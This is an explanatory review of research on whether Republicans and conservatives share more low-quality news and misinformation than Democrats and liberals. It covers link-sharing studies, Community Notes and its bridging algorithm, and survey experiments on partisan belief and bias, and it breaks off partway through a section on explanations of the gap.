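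Greene repeated the analysis with six lists of low-quality sites, and Republicans shared more from every list. In 2021, between 64% and 83% of Republican members posted at least one link to a listed site, depending on the list, compared with 5% to 13% of Democrats. None of the lists included Fox News, so the result does not depend on how one classifies the largest conservative outlet. Bernie Sanders was an outlier among Democrats, with about 4% of his links going to low-quality sites, but more than a hundred Republicans had a higher percentage.

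The gap grew over the period. By 2021, about one in fifteen Republican links went to a low-quality site. New members contributed to the rise, but every group of Republicans, whatever year they were first elected, shared a higher proportion of these links in 2021 than in 2018.

*Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) found much the same on Twitter, using a different rating of news sites. The researchers took up to 3,200 recent tweets from each politician's account, dated between January 2016 and March 2022, and counted links to sites with a NewsGuard score below 60. These rose from 2.4% of Republicans' links in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, but stayed at 0.4% of Democrats' links. A second list, which the researchers compiled independently of NewsGuard, also showed a steep rise for Republicans and none for Democrats.

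Over the whole period, the Twitter figures were 3.86% for Republicans and 0.43% for Democrats, a ratio of 9 to 1. Greene's ratio for Facebook was much larger, at 46 to 1, but the difference in percentage points was similar, at 3.4 on Twitter and 4.1 on Facebook. The ratios differ so much because the Democrats' share is so close to zero that a few extra links can multiply it several times. Percentage points are usually more informative for someone choosing sources, since they show how many links a filter would remove from each side.

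In both studies, more than nine in ten links shared by Republican politicians met the quality threshold. Greene notes that members of Congress are more active online than most people, which alone makes them more likely to post at least one low-quality link. In earlier research he cites, ordinary Republicans shared about five times as many low-quality links as ordinary Democrats, so the gap among politicians is a poor estimate of the gap among their voters.

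### Mainstream conservatives and the radical right

Lasser and colleagues applied the same method to the German and British parliaments. For the main party on each side, the table shows the percentage of links that led to untrustworthy sites.

| Country | Main party of the right | Main party of the left | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans, 3.86% | Democrats, 0.43% | 9.1 | 3.44 |
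| Germany | CDU/CSU, 0.18% | SPD, 0.03% | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives, 0.25% | Labour, 0.05% | 4.7 | 0.19 |

The right-hand party has the higher figure in each country, and someone who quoted only the ratios could describe a general fault of conservatives. But the German and British gaps amount to one or two links in a thousand, and the mainstream conservatives in both countries shared a smaller proportion of untrustworthy links than American Democrats did. (The German figures need some caution, because NewsGuard had rated only 145 German-language sites, compared with 6,860 in English.)

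In Germany, the large gap comes from the radical-right party AfD, which sent 8.3% of its links to untrustworthy sites in 2016–2018 and 6.4% in 2020–2022, more than the Republicans in either period. Germany's far-left parties also shared more of these links than its centrist parties.

Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *When Do Parties Lie?*, looked for the same pattern in 26 countries, mostly European. They used 32 million tweets by 8,198 members of parliament from 2017 to 2022, and took ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and a Wikipedia list of fake news sites. Excluding links to social media, the tweets contained about 2.9 million links, and about a fifth of these had a rating. Törnberg and Chueri scored each rated link from 0 ("very low" factuality) to 1 ("very high") and averaged the scores for each of 177 parties.

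Their statistical model separates a party's position on the left-right scale from its populism, meaning how far it sets a pure people against a corrupt elite. In outline, it is

$$g(F) = b_0 + b_1R + b_2P + b_3(R \times P)$$

where *F* is the party's expected factuality, *R* its position from left to right, *P* its populism from 0 to 1, and *g* a transformation that keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. The full model also allows for differences between countries and for features such as whether the party is in government. Moving one step to the right changes *g(F)* by *b₁* + *b₃P*. For a party with no populism, only *b₁* remains, and it was not significantly different from zero. The combined term *b₃* was significant: the more populist the parties, the more the right-wing ones fell behind the left-wing ones.

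Törnberg and Chueri conclude that low factuality is specific to the radical populist right, and that neither right-wing politics nor populism is enough by itself. Their model supports this for parties at the non-populist end of the scale. A second model, which compared party families, fits the conclusion less well. Radical-right parties had the lowest predicted factuality, significantly below Christian democrats, liberals, social democrats and most other families, but not significantly below conservative parties. They suggest that the border between conservative and radical-right parties has blurred in recent years.

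Törnberg and Chueri also checked a sample of 50 articles from each of the five levels of factuality, and the person who judged them did not know how the outlets had scored. Most of the articles from low-factuality outlets were false or misleading, which makes it less likely that the politicians were picking out the accurate stories from those outlets. Few studies of sharing include such a check.

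*Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* found that, on Twitter in Italy, the percentage of links to non-reputable sources was more than 30 times as high in one political community as in the next-highest community. That community combined supporters of Forza Italia, a centre-right party, with those of the Lega and Fratelli d'Italia, which are further right, so the figure doesn't show which party's supporters were responsible.

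The generalization that "conservatives share low-quality news" is therefore misleading for Germany and Britain. It does describe the main right-wing party in the United States, because the Republicans' figures are closer to the AfD's than to those of the CDU/CSU or the British Conservatives.

### A claim that needed rewording

Counts of links miss false statements that politicians make in their own words, so Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, used fact-checks instead. They scored 816 public figures and organisations that had at least three verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Falsity scores ranged from 0 (all checked statements true) to 1 (all entirely false). A Twitter user's exposure score is the average falsity score of the accounts they follow among those 816.

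Users who were more conservative had higher exposure scores. The researchers then asked whether people with more extreme views were exposed to more misinformation than moderates on their own side. According to the paper's abstract as first published in November 2022, this was true for conservatives "but not for users estimated to be liberal".

The original abstract wrongly limited the association between extremity and exposure to conservatives. Three weeks later, Mosleh and Rand's *Author Correction* (2022) replaced the sentence with one stating that the association is stronger for conservatives than for liberals. The coefficient linking extremity to exposure is 0.825 among conservatives and 0.160 among liberals, and both are statistically significant. Anyone who relied on the original abstract would have missed the weaker association among liberals. This is an easy mistake to make when a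 writer wants to stress a large difference.

The corrected finding still depends on PolitiFact's choice of statements. If its staff more often pick doubtful remarks by one party and notable true ones by the other, the falsity scores will exaggerate the difference between the parties, even if each verdict is sound. Whether someone follows an account is also only a rough measure of whether they see its posts.

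### Motives, beliefs and voters

These records don't show why people share a link. The University of Amsterdam's *Radical right populists deliberately undermining democracy with misinformation* (2025), a public statement about Törnberg and Chueri's study, attributes a motive in its title. In it, Törnberg describes misinformation as a tool for destabilising democracies. Some politicians may have that motive, but average factuality scores can't establish it. Törnberg and Chueri write in the paper that nobody can know whether a given politician believes the messages they share. They add that a party may get a low score only because it has close relations with outlets with poor standards.

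People sometimes share articles to mock them, but two studies suggest that hostile sharing is not the main explanation. Posts under attack usually attract an unusual number of comments relative to likes and shares, and Greene found that Republicans' posts with low-quality links did not. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 presidential election and found that openly hostile quotations were a very small share of them. However, people can share a headline because they approve of it or enjoy it, without being convinced that it is true.

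Researchers have to ask people questions to get a better idea of what they believe. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* combines survey answers with Twitter data. The researchers chose 139 popular articles between November 2019 and February 2020, surveyed people about each one, and traced its spread on Twitter. This let them estimate how many users had seen an article and how receptive those users were likely to be. Each weekday they took one top article from liberal low-quality outlets and one from conservative low-quality outlets, so the study can't show which side's outlets produce more misinformation.

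As with the combined rating, a "low-quality" label can partly reflect partisanship. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* counts hyperpartisan sites as low-credibility in its list of 570 sites.

Active users are also a poor sample of voters. Li and colleagues placed users on a left-right scale by the news outlets they retweeted, and counted each user once for every month in which they were active. The left made up 60.0% of the total and the right 27.6%, though Joe Biden won the 2020 election with about 51% of the vote to Donald Trump's 47%. This imbalance affects totals as well as averages. If users on both sides posted equally often, the left could share as many low-quality links as the right even if its average user shared them less than half as often.

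Sampling tweets adds a further distortion, because someone who posts a hundred times a day is far more likely to appear in the sample than someone who posts once a month. Angermaier and colleagues corrected for this by giving frequent posters a lower chance of selection, but they still required accounts to have at least 100 lifetime tweets and 40 followers. Grinberg and colleagues came closer to sampling the electorate by using voter records, and their panel broadly resembled a representative sample of American voters on Twitter, but neither study included voters who did not use Twitter.

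## Studies in which both parties judge what is misleading

If the fact-checkers, journalists and academics behind most of the evidence on sharing lean left, the gap between the parties may partly reflect their own politics. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour one side. This distrust is a good reason to repeat the measurements with judges from both parties, though it doesn't prove that fact-checkers are biased. Researchers have since asked ordinary Republicans and Democrats to rate outlets, and have counted the corrections on X that users with opposing views approved.

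### Ordinary people as judges of outlets

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang and three colleagues began with the common complaint that Twitter suspended conservatives more often than liberals. Mosleh (2024) describes the method in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, a statement for the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the election in October 2020. Half had used #Trump2020 at least once, and half had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

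The researchers then looked at the news each user had shared in the month before the election. They rated the sources with the fact-checkers' trust scores that Lin and colleagues also compared, which cover 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 fake news sites. By these ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

To remove the fact-checkers' politics from the result, the researchers also had laypeople rate the sites. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the 970 raters were a nationally representative sample balanced between Republicans and Democrats. Based on their ratings, the ratio was again about four to one. When the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings, the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links.

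Lay raters gave relatively good scores to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, as well as to the New York Times and the Washington Post. They gave the lowest scores to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now. These ratings do not appear to favour left-wing outlets, so it is hard to attribute the gap to left-leaning professionals who dislike conservative newspapers.

Laypeople may distrust a site only because they have never heard of it. If one side relied more on obscure but accurate sites, even a balanced panel would exaggerate the gap. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested judgements of articles instead of outlets in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, and their results are somewhat reassuring. Three fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking, and 1,128 Americans rated the same articles from the headline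 and opening alone. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

The suspension figures are therefore poor evidence of bias at Twitter, since a neutral rule against misinformation would also have removed more of the Trump group. They are not evidence that Twitter was fair either, because the researchers did not know why it had suspended any particular account. The Trump group's accounts also looked more likely to be bots, which may be another reason more of them were suspended. Mosleh accepts that the analysis cannot rule out some bias.

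David Rand, who co-wrote the study, cautions that these users are not representative of Americans in general, so the result does not show that the average conservative is more likely to spread misinformation than the average liberal. He adds that the result covers a particular period, but the researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people from 16 countries, so the pattern was not limited to one election.

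### How the bridging algorithm works

Community Notes, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, lets volunteers on X write short corrections to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note needed a "helpful" rating from at least 84% of its raters, so a large group with one political outlook could get its notes published without anyone else's support. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that the platform replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022.

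A bridging algorithm approves a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's version predicts each rating with this formula, which Wojcik and colleagues published:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *r̂* is the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 not helpful. The baseline *μ* reflects how readily people rate notes helpful in general, and *i_u* reflects how lenient this user is. *f_u* and *f_n* are the positions of the user and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. *i_n* is the note's appeal after allowing for everyone's viewpoint. X shows the note if *i_n* is at least 0.40, labels it unhelpful if *i_n* is −0.08 or below, and otherwise waits for more ratings.

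The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's party, and places people who rate the same notes alike close together. It chooses the values that minimize prediction error plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on *i_n* than on *f_n*, so the algorithm attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose that *μ* is 0.2, every rater is equally lenient (*i_u* = 0), and raters sit at either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Each of these invented notes has ten ratings:

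| Note | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Overall | Old 84% rule | *i_n* | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | Shown | 0.29 | Not shown |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | Not shown | 0.59 | Shown |
| C | 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | Shown | 0.13 | Not shown |

For notes A and B, the score is close to the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the baseline of 0.2. Note A has 100% approval on the left and 0% on the right, so its average is 0.5 and its score is about 0.3. Note B has 80% approval on both sides, so its score is about 0.6. Note C has no ratings from the right, so it could be popular because it is good or because it suits the left. In this case, the penalty makes the algorithm attribute most of the note's popularity to viewpoint.

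The real algorithm estimates the raters' positions at the same time as the notes', and X has added models and checks since 2022. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed a sample of Twitter users notes that the original version had scored highly. Nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The notes still made people less likely to agree with the misleading posts, and this effect did not differ significantly between the parties.

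### Whose posts received notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used these notes to identify misleading posts without relying on professional fact-checkers or links to news sites. They examined 218,382 notes that called English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024 misleading. They treated a post as misleading when the algorithm approved a note saying so.

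| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 218,382 proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Share of proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Number of notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

Republicans' posts attracted about one and a half times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and each of those notes was about one and a half times as likely to pass. As a result, Republicans' posts received 70% of the 19,569 helpful notes, 2.3 times as many as Democrats' posts. The difference in pass rates remained after the researchers controlled for topic and for the poster's follower count, verified status and number of posts.

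Republicans wrote most of the posts with helpful notes on every topic: 63.7% on the economy, 68.8% on science, 73.3% on politics, 81.9% on health and 66.9% outside these four topics. Some corrected posts have nothing to do with politics. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (2025) includes the example of a post claiming that leaked footage proved the video game GTA 6 would come out the following week.

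Posting volume does not appear to explain why Republicans received more notes. The researchers drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", dated from 2014 to 2024, and estimated each author's party. Democrats wrote more of the posts, although the Republican share had risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022. The gap per post should therefore be even larger than 2.3. However, this comparison does not account for how many people saw the posts, and contributors can only annotate what they see. If Republicans' posts reached more people, they would have attracted more notes even with the same proportion of misleading ones.

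The researchers inferred each poster's party from two estimates based on the accounts the person followed. Where these disagreed or one was missing, they added a language model's classification of the person's recent posts. At least two methods had to agree. Used alone, the two estimates based on followed accounts give ratios of 1.7 and 2.1, smaller than the 2.3 found when agreement was required. One likely reason is that requiring agreement removes people whose politics are hard to classify, which would make 2.3 a comparison of clearer partisans. Posts in English can also come from outside the United States, where "Republican" may be a poor description of someone who follows American politicians.

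### Which posts people choose to correct

The most serious difficulty for the study is that contributors choose which posts to annotate. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, concludes that partisanship is central both to that choice and to how people rate notes.

Renault and colleagues reply that the bridging algorithm should correct for this. If left-leaning contributors had proposed too many notes on Republicans' posts, raters on the right would have rejected the unfair ones, and the gap would have been smaller among notes rated helpful than among proposed notes, but it was larger.

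This is a good answer to the charge that unfair notes created the gap, but it doesn't deal with selective attention, because the algorithm can only filter notes that someone has written. Suppose Republicans and Democrats each write 1,000 misleading posts, and contributors write accurate notes on 300 of the Republicans' posts and 130 of the Democrats'. If raters approve every note, the ratio of Republican to Democratic posts with notes will be 2.3, even though both parties were equally misleading.

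The gap could also be wider among helpful notes because the notes about Democrats were poor. That would lower the share of those notes rated helpful without changing how many of the Democrats' posts were misleading. For example, contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status. Either most of these notes were weak or Democrats refused to approve sound ones, and the counts don't show which.

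In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) used the same 218,382 notes to infer each rater's political leaning from whether they tended to support notes against Republicans' or Democrats' posts. The average rater leaned slightly Democratic, while the most active tenth were more polarized and leaned mainly Republican. There is therefore little sign that Democrats dominated the rating process. However, the measure is partly circular, because if Republicans do post more misleading content, a fair rater will support more notes against them and be classified as leaning Democratic.

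The same data suggest that scrutiny is uneven. The notes concerned posts by 18,251 Republican accounts and 20,889 Democratic ones, or about 7.2 proposed notes per Republican account and 4.2 per Democratic account. Raters also return to the same authors more often than chance would predict. Close attention to a limited number of prolific accounts could explain part of the gap, although those accounts may have drawn that attention by posting misleading content.

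A better test would use posts chosen by someone other than the note writers. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, came closer by studying 98,685 English-language posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Republicans' posts were more likely to receive a note, as were posts that the language model GPT-4.1 rated as more misleading, which suggests that contributors respond to more than the author's party. But users chose which posts to request notes for, so the sample was not random. An ideal study would draw posts at random, weight them by views, and have balanced panels judge all of them, including those nobody had challenged.

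How notes are written has also changed since the period Renault and colleagues studied. *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that X began allowing AI accounts to write notes in late 2025, and that these accounts wrote 7.4% of notes but 13.9% of the notes X displayed. A new count could therefore give a different ratio even if neither party had changed what it posts.

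### Agreement and truth

People who usually disagree can agree on something false, and an accurate note stays hidden if they fail to agree on it. If Republicans reject sound corrections of a claim that most of them believe, the study will undercount misleading posts by Republicans, and the same applies to Democrats. A false claim that both parties believe may never receive a note.

The rules also give raters a reason to predict what others will think. In September 2022 the platform began granting and withdrawing the right to write notes partly based on how well a person's ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line then moved toward the majority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users active before and after the change, the correlation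 between their ratings and their closeness to a note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Raters might have become fairer, which would also weaken the link between viewpoint and rating. Bertani and colleagues found that polarization had already fallen in the months after bridging replaced the majority rule, and suggest that the new rule encouraged people to judge notes across political lines. Alimohammadi and colleagues favour strategic conformity as the explanation, partly because people who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers did. All the posts that Renault and colleagues studied date from after the rule took effect, so some of the agreement they relied on may have been less independent than it looked.

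The viewpoint line is also only an indirect measure of party. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that it needed two dimensions. One corresponds to left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over trust, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But a correction that left and right both accept can evidently go unpublished because people who distrust institutions reject it, and this could matter a good deal for health claims.

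A few raters can also affect which notes count as agreed on by both sides, and so which notes appear. Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, and 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (about 3%) lost their helpful status. That is far too few to reverse a ratio of 2.3, even if every lost note had been on a Republican's post.

### Whether "misinformation" is a fair category

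Some critics reject this research altogether because they think "misinformation" has no agreed meaning. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the category is vague and subjective enough to serve as cover for bias against particular opinions. The New York Post went further and accused the *Nature* researchers of concocting "fake science" to justify censorship, as F. D. Flam recounts in *Why it's getting harder to study, combat fake news* (2024), a column for Bloomberg Opinion.

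The *Nature* study replies that it did not impose its own definition of misinformation. The gap remained when Republicans alone decided which outlets to trust, so it "cannot be easily attributed to partisan bias" among the people who define misinformation. On that basis, *Reason* says the study complicates the Republican complaint about moderators. Renault and colleagues make a similar argument about notes. They say their result undercuts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's case for dropping professional fact-checkers, since Republicans receive more corrections under the replacement system too.

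These replies work best for outright fabrication. A helpful note may instead add missing context to a statement that is literally true, and reasonable people can disagree about which omissions matter. Jennifer Allen and David Rand acknowledged in Scientific American in 2024 that research on misleading but not strictly false content is much more open to charges of bias than research on obvious falsehoods. But they argued that studying only obvious falsehoods would miss most of the problem.

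The critics have a stronger point about timing. Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, and Reason suggests that after 2016 Democrats were more likely to share dubious explanations of Hillary Clinton's defeat. Flam adds that Biden's supporters did not seem upset when he incorrectly said in 2021 that vaccinated people could not spread COVID-19. The *Nature* study acknowledges that the pattern could differ at other times. Rand says its argument about suspensions would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them.

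## Survey experiments on belief and sharing, and explanations of the gap

People on the right might share more low-quality news because they like it more, or because more of it reaches them. Researchers can't easily separate the two using social media records, since every user sees a different feed. In a survey experiment, they can show everyone the same items, but the results then depend on which items they choose.

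Suppose people on both sides believe 60% of the false claims that favour their own side and 20% of those that favour the other, so they are equally biased. If a researcher tests ten false claims and eight of them favour the right, people on the right will believe 52% of the claims and people on the left 28%. With five claims favouring each side, both groups will believe 40%. The balanced list is better for comparing people's biases. The lopsided list gives a better estimate of how misinformed each side is, but only if false claims in circulation really do favour the right by eight to two.

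*Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation* used 32 messages, each summarizing a little-known social science finding. Half supported a liberal view and half a conservative one, and the researchers reversed half of the messages to make them false. The messages were new to the participants, so nobody could have learned the answers from their usual news. But a list like this can't show which side believes more of the falsehoods that actually circulate.

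### Belief in widely shared claims

Earlier surveys often asked about topics such as Barack Obama's birthplace, on which prominent Republicans had made misleading statements. Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions*, instead chose claims by how much attention they got. Every two weeks for six months in 2019, they took the 5,000 news stories with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter and picked 20 widely shared ones, ten true and ten false. A panel that began with 1,204 Americans then judged a total of 240 short statements based on these stories.

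Garrett and Bond measured each person's "sensitivity", which is the chance that the person rates a random true statement as more believable than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. Conservatives had lower sensitivity than liberals, and strong conservatives' scores were closer to 0.5 than to those of strong liberals. Conservatives were also more inclined to call a statement true, whether or not it was. Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) gives two examples. 41% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats were sure of a false claim that Hillary Clinton had sold a fifth of America's uranium to Russia in return for donations, while 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were sure of a true report about overcrowded migrant facilities in Texas.

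Five Democrats and five Republicans, recruited separately, judged which party each statement would help if it were true. Of the true statements, 65% helped the left and 10% the right. Of the false ones, 46% helped the right and 23% the left. With this mix, a liberal who knew nothing about the news would get about 69% of the answers right by believing everything that helped the left, rejecting everything that helped the right and guessing at the rest. A conservative who did the reverse would get about 31%.

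The panel's answers partly fit this account. Predicted sensitivity rose from 0.63 to 0.77 as the share of true statements that helped a person's own party rose from 10% to 90%. Conservatives still did worse after Garrett and Bond controlled for the mix of claims, though Ohio State University calls the remaining difference slight. Garrett says their data can't explain it.

The study can't show how many false stories circulated in total, because it used ten true and ten false stories each time. It also left out stories whose main claims were not clearly true or false, so it excluded the misleading but accurate reporting that critics of reputable newspapers complain about. The study took place while Donald Trump was president, and accurate reports of a government's failures usually hurt the party in power. The same method might find fewer true stories that help the left under a Democratic president.

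### Sharing when politics looks like a fight

Xiajing Zhu and Cornelia Pechmann, marketing researchers at the University of California, Irvine, studied whether political conflict makes people more willing to share misinformation. Their paper, *Political Polarization Triggers Conservatives' Misinformation Spread to Attain Ingroup Dominance*, covers six studies, three of them experiments. Dolan (2025) describes each one in *Conservatives share more false claims in polarized settings, research reveals*.

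In the first experiment, 283 American adults read quotations from political leaders that presented the parties as either cooperating or fighting. They then rated how likely they were to share dubious partisan posts. The second experiment, with 581 adults, separated posts that praised the reader's side from posts that attacked the other. In the third, 288 adults read a mock news feed of seven articles adapted from real stories to emphasise either conflict or cooperation. Each time, conservatives were more willing than liberals to share misinformation after reading about conflict, but the two groups were about equally willing after reading about cooperation. Zhu and Pechmann attribute the difference to conservatives' stronger wish for their side to dominate.

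Participants saw the same posts with the party names swapped. For example, Republicans read that Democratic senators were secretly pro-Russia, and Democrats read the same about Republican senators, according to Zhu and Pechmann's summary for the American Marketing Association (2024). Both sides had an equal supply of falsehoods that favored them, so a shortage on the left can't explain the result. The two versions may not have been equally plausible, though, since people may have heard one many times before. Participants also only said what they would share, so the study didn't measure actual sharing.

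The other three studies used existing records. In two of them, statements by public figures on the right were less accurate than statements by those on the left only when the topic was polarized or polarization in the news was rising. Both relied on statements that PolitiFact had chosen to check, so they have the same selection problem as Mosleh and Rand's falsity scores. The third study examined presidents' speeches for language about group dominance and did not measure misinformation.

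In their summary, Zhu and Pechmann write that Republicans spread misinformation even though they may understand that it is very likely false. The paper's abstract describes the posts as inaccurate "but not necessarily understood to be false", which is a weaker and safer claim.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether a calmer atmosphere would close the gap. Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, had 785 people who share political news play a money game with an imaginary member of the other party. The partner gave them either $8 or nothing in each round. People with the generous partner felt less hostile to the other party, by an amount equal to about seven years' growth in American partisan hostility, but they were no less willing to share false headlines. The change in hostility was small (0.15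 standard deviations), so a larger one might have had an effect. Another possible explanation is that people share false headlines because they feel they are in a contest, rather than because they dislike their opponents.

### Whether both sides are equally biased

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives are more biased than liberals. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments, with 18,815 participants in total, that tested whether people judge the same information more favourably when it suits their politics. In a well-known example, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about studies with the same methods but opposite results, and each group thought the research was better when it liked the result.

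The average bias, expressed as a correlation, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The average difference within studies was 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero. Individual experiments varied so much that citing only one could make either group look more biased. In one experiment on gun control, the bias was 0.072 for liberals and 0.352 for conservatives. In another on the same topic, it was 0.270 for liberals and −0.248 for conservatives, who preferred the information that went against their own side.

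Baron and Jost objected to this conclusion in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that the original researchers had chosen topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between left and right. They also said the experiments did not measure irrational bias, because it is reasonable to judge new information in light of existing beliefs. In their view, it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy.

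Ditto and his co-authors replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered many of the main disputes in American politics, including abortion, immigration, taxes and global warming. Most of the researchers had not set out to compare left and right, so they had little reason to want a particular answer. And if researchers' politics did influence their choices, a mostly liberal profession could just as easily have picked topics that hid liberal bias.

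Their answer about rationality uses Bayes's theorem:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose someone puts the odds that the death penalty deters murder at four to one, then reads a study whose result is twice as likely if it does not. The likelihood ratio is one half, so the new odds should be two to one. The prior odds already include the person's earlier opinion. If that opinion also determines how good the study seems, it counts twice, and in the extreme no contrary evidence could change the person's mind. Ditto and colleagues therefore excluded experiments that measured only people's opinions on the issue afterwards, and kept those that asked people to evaluate the information itself.

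This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a result that contradicts a lot of solid earlier evidence is some reason to suspect a mistake in the study. Baron and Jost are also right that these experiments don't measure accuracy. The experiments test whether people apply the same standard to both sides, and two equally biased groups can hold very different numbers of false beliefs, like the two groups with the ten invented claims. Equal bias is therefore compatible with Garrett and Bond's results.

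### Belief in conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy theories shows how much a survey's choice of items matters. According to *Conspiracy Theories*, the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent found that liberals were more inclined to believe that President Bush had ordered the attacks of 11 September 2001. False claims about Obama's birthplace appeal more to conservatives. A survey that asked about only one of these claims would make one side look far more gullible.

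Enders, Uscinski and colleagues (2023), in *On modeling the correlates of conspiracy thinking*, separated belief in particular theories from a general tendency to see conspiracies behind events. Party and ideology often predict belief in a particular theory, especially when one side's politicians promote it. Neither predicted the general tendency once the researchers controlled for many psychological traits. But if conservatives and liberals differed in some of those traits, and the traits encouraged conspiracy thinking, controlling for them could hide a link between ideology and the general tendency.

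Results are less uniform outside the United States. *Conspiracy Mentality* describes a study of 26 countries in which the general tendency to believe in conspiracies was strongest among supporters of parties that people saw as extreme right-wing and opposed to liberal values. Törnberg and Chueri found a similar pattern among politicians, with the radical populist right sharing the least factual links.

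### Four explanations and what they predict

The gap could come from the people on each side, the news available to them, the rewards for politicians and publishers, or the position of a side that is losing. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | If both sides see equally useful falsehoods | If Republicans lose power | In other countries |
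|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in people | The gap remains | Little change | Conservatives generally do worse |
| Differences in supply | The gap mostly disappears | The gap narrows as mainstream news turns to Democrats' failures | The gap depends on each country's outlets |
| Rewards to politicians and publishers | The gap remains where the rewards differ | The gap follows the rewards | The gap depends on each party's leaders and media |
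| Position of the losing side | The gap remains while one side is behind | The gap widens | The less popular side does worse |

The gap may reflect differences between conservatives and liberals themselves. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, cite evidence that conservatives care more about conformity and tradition and have a stronger wish to share a view of reality with like-minded people. They propose that misinformation therefore affects conservatives more, but they did not test this. The difference that remained in Garrett and Bond's study fits this explanation, as do Zhu and Pechmann's experiments, in which both sides had equivalent falsehoods to share.

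In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), motivating people to be accurate closed a substantial part of the accuracy gap between liberals and conservatives. The motivation improved people's judgement of true headlines but not false ones, so part of the measured gap may reflect an unwillingness to believe true news rather than belief in false news.

**Differences in supply.** *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) linked survey answers from about 2,300 American Twitter users to their tweets. People who disliked the other party more shared more fake news, while political knowledge and a habit of analytical thinking made little difference. Dislike of the other party also predicted how much mainstream news people shared, so users seemed to share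 fake and mainstream news for the same purpose.

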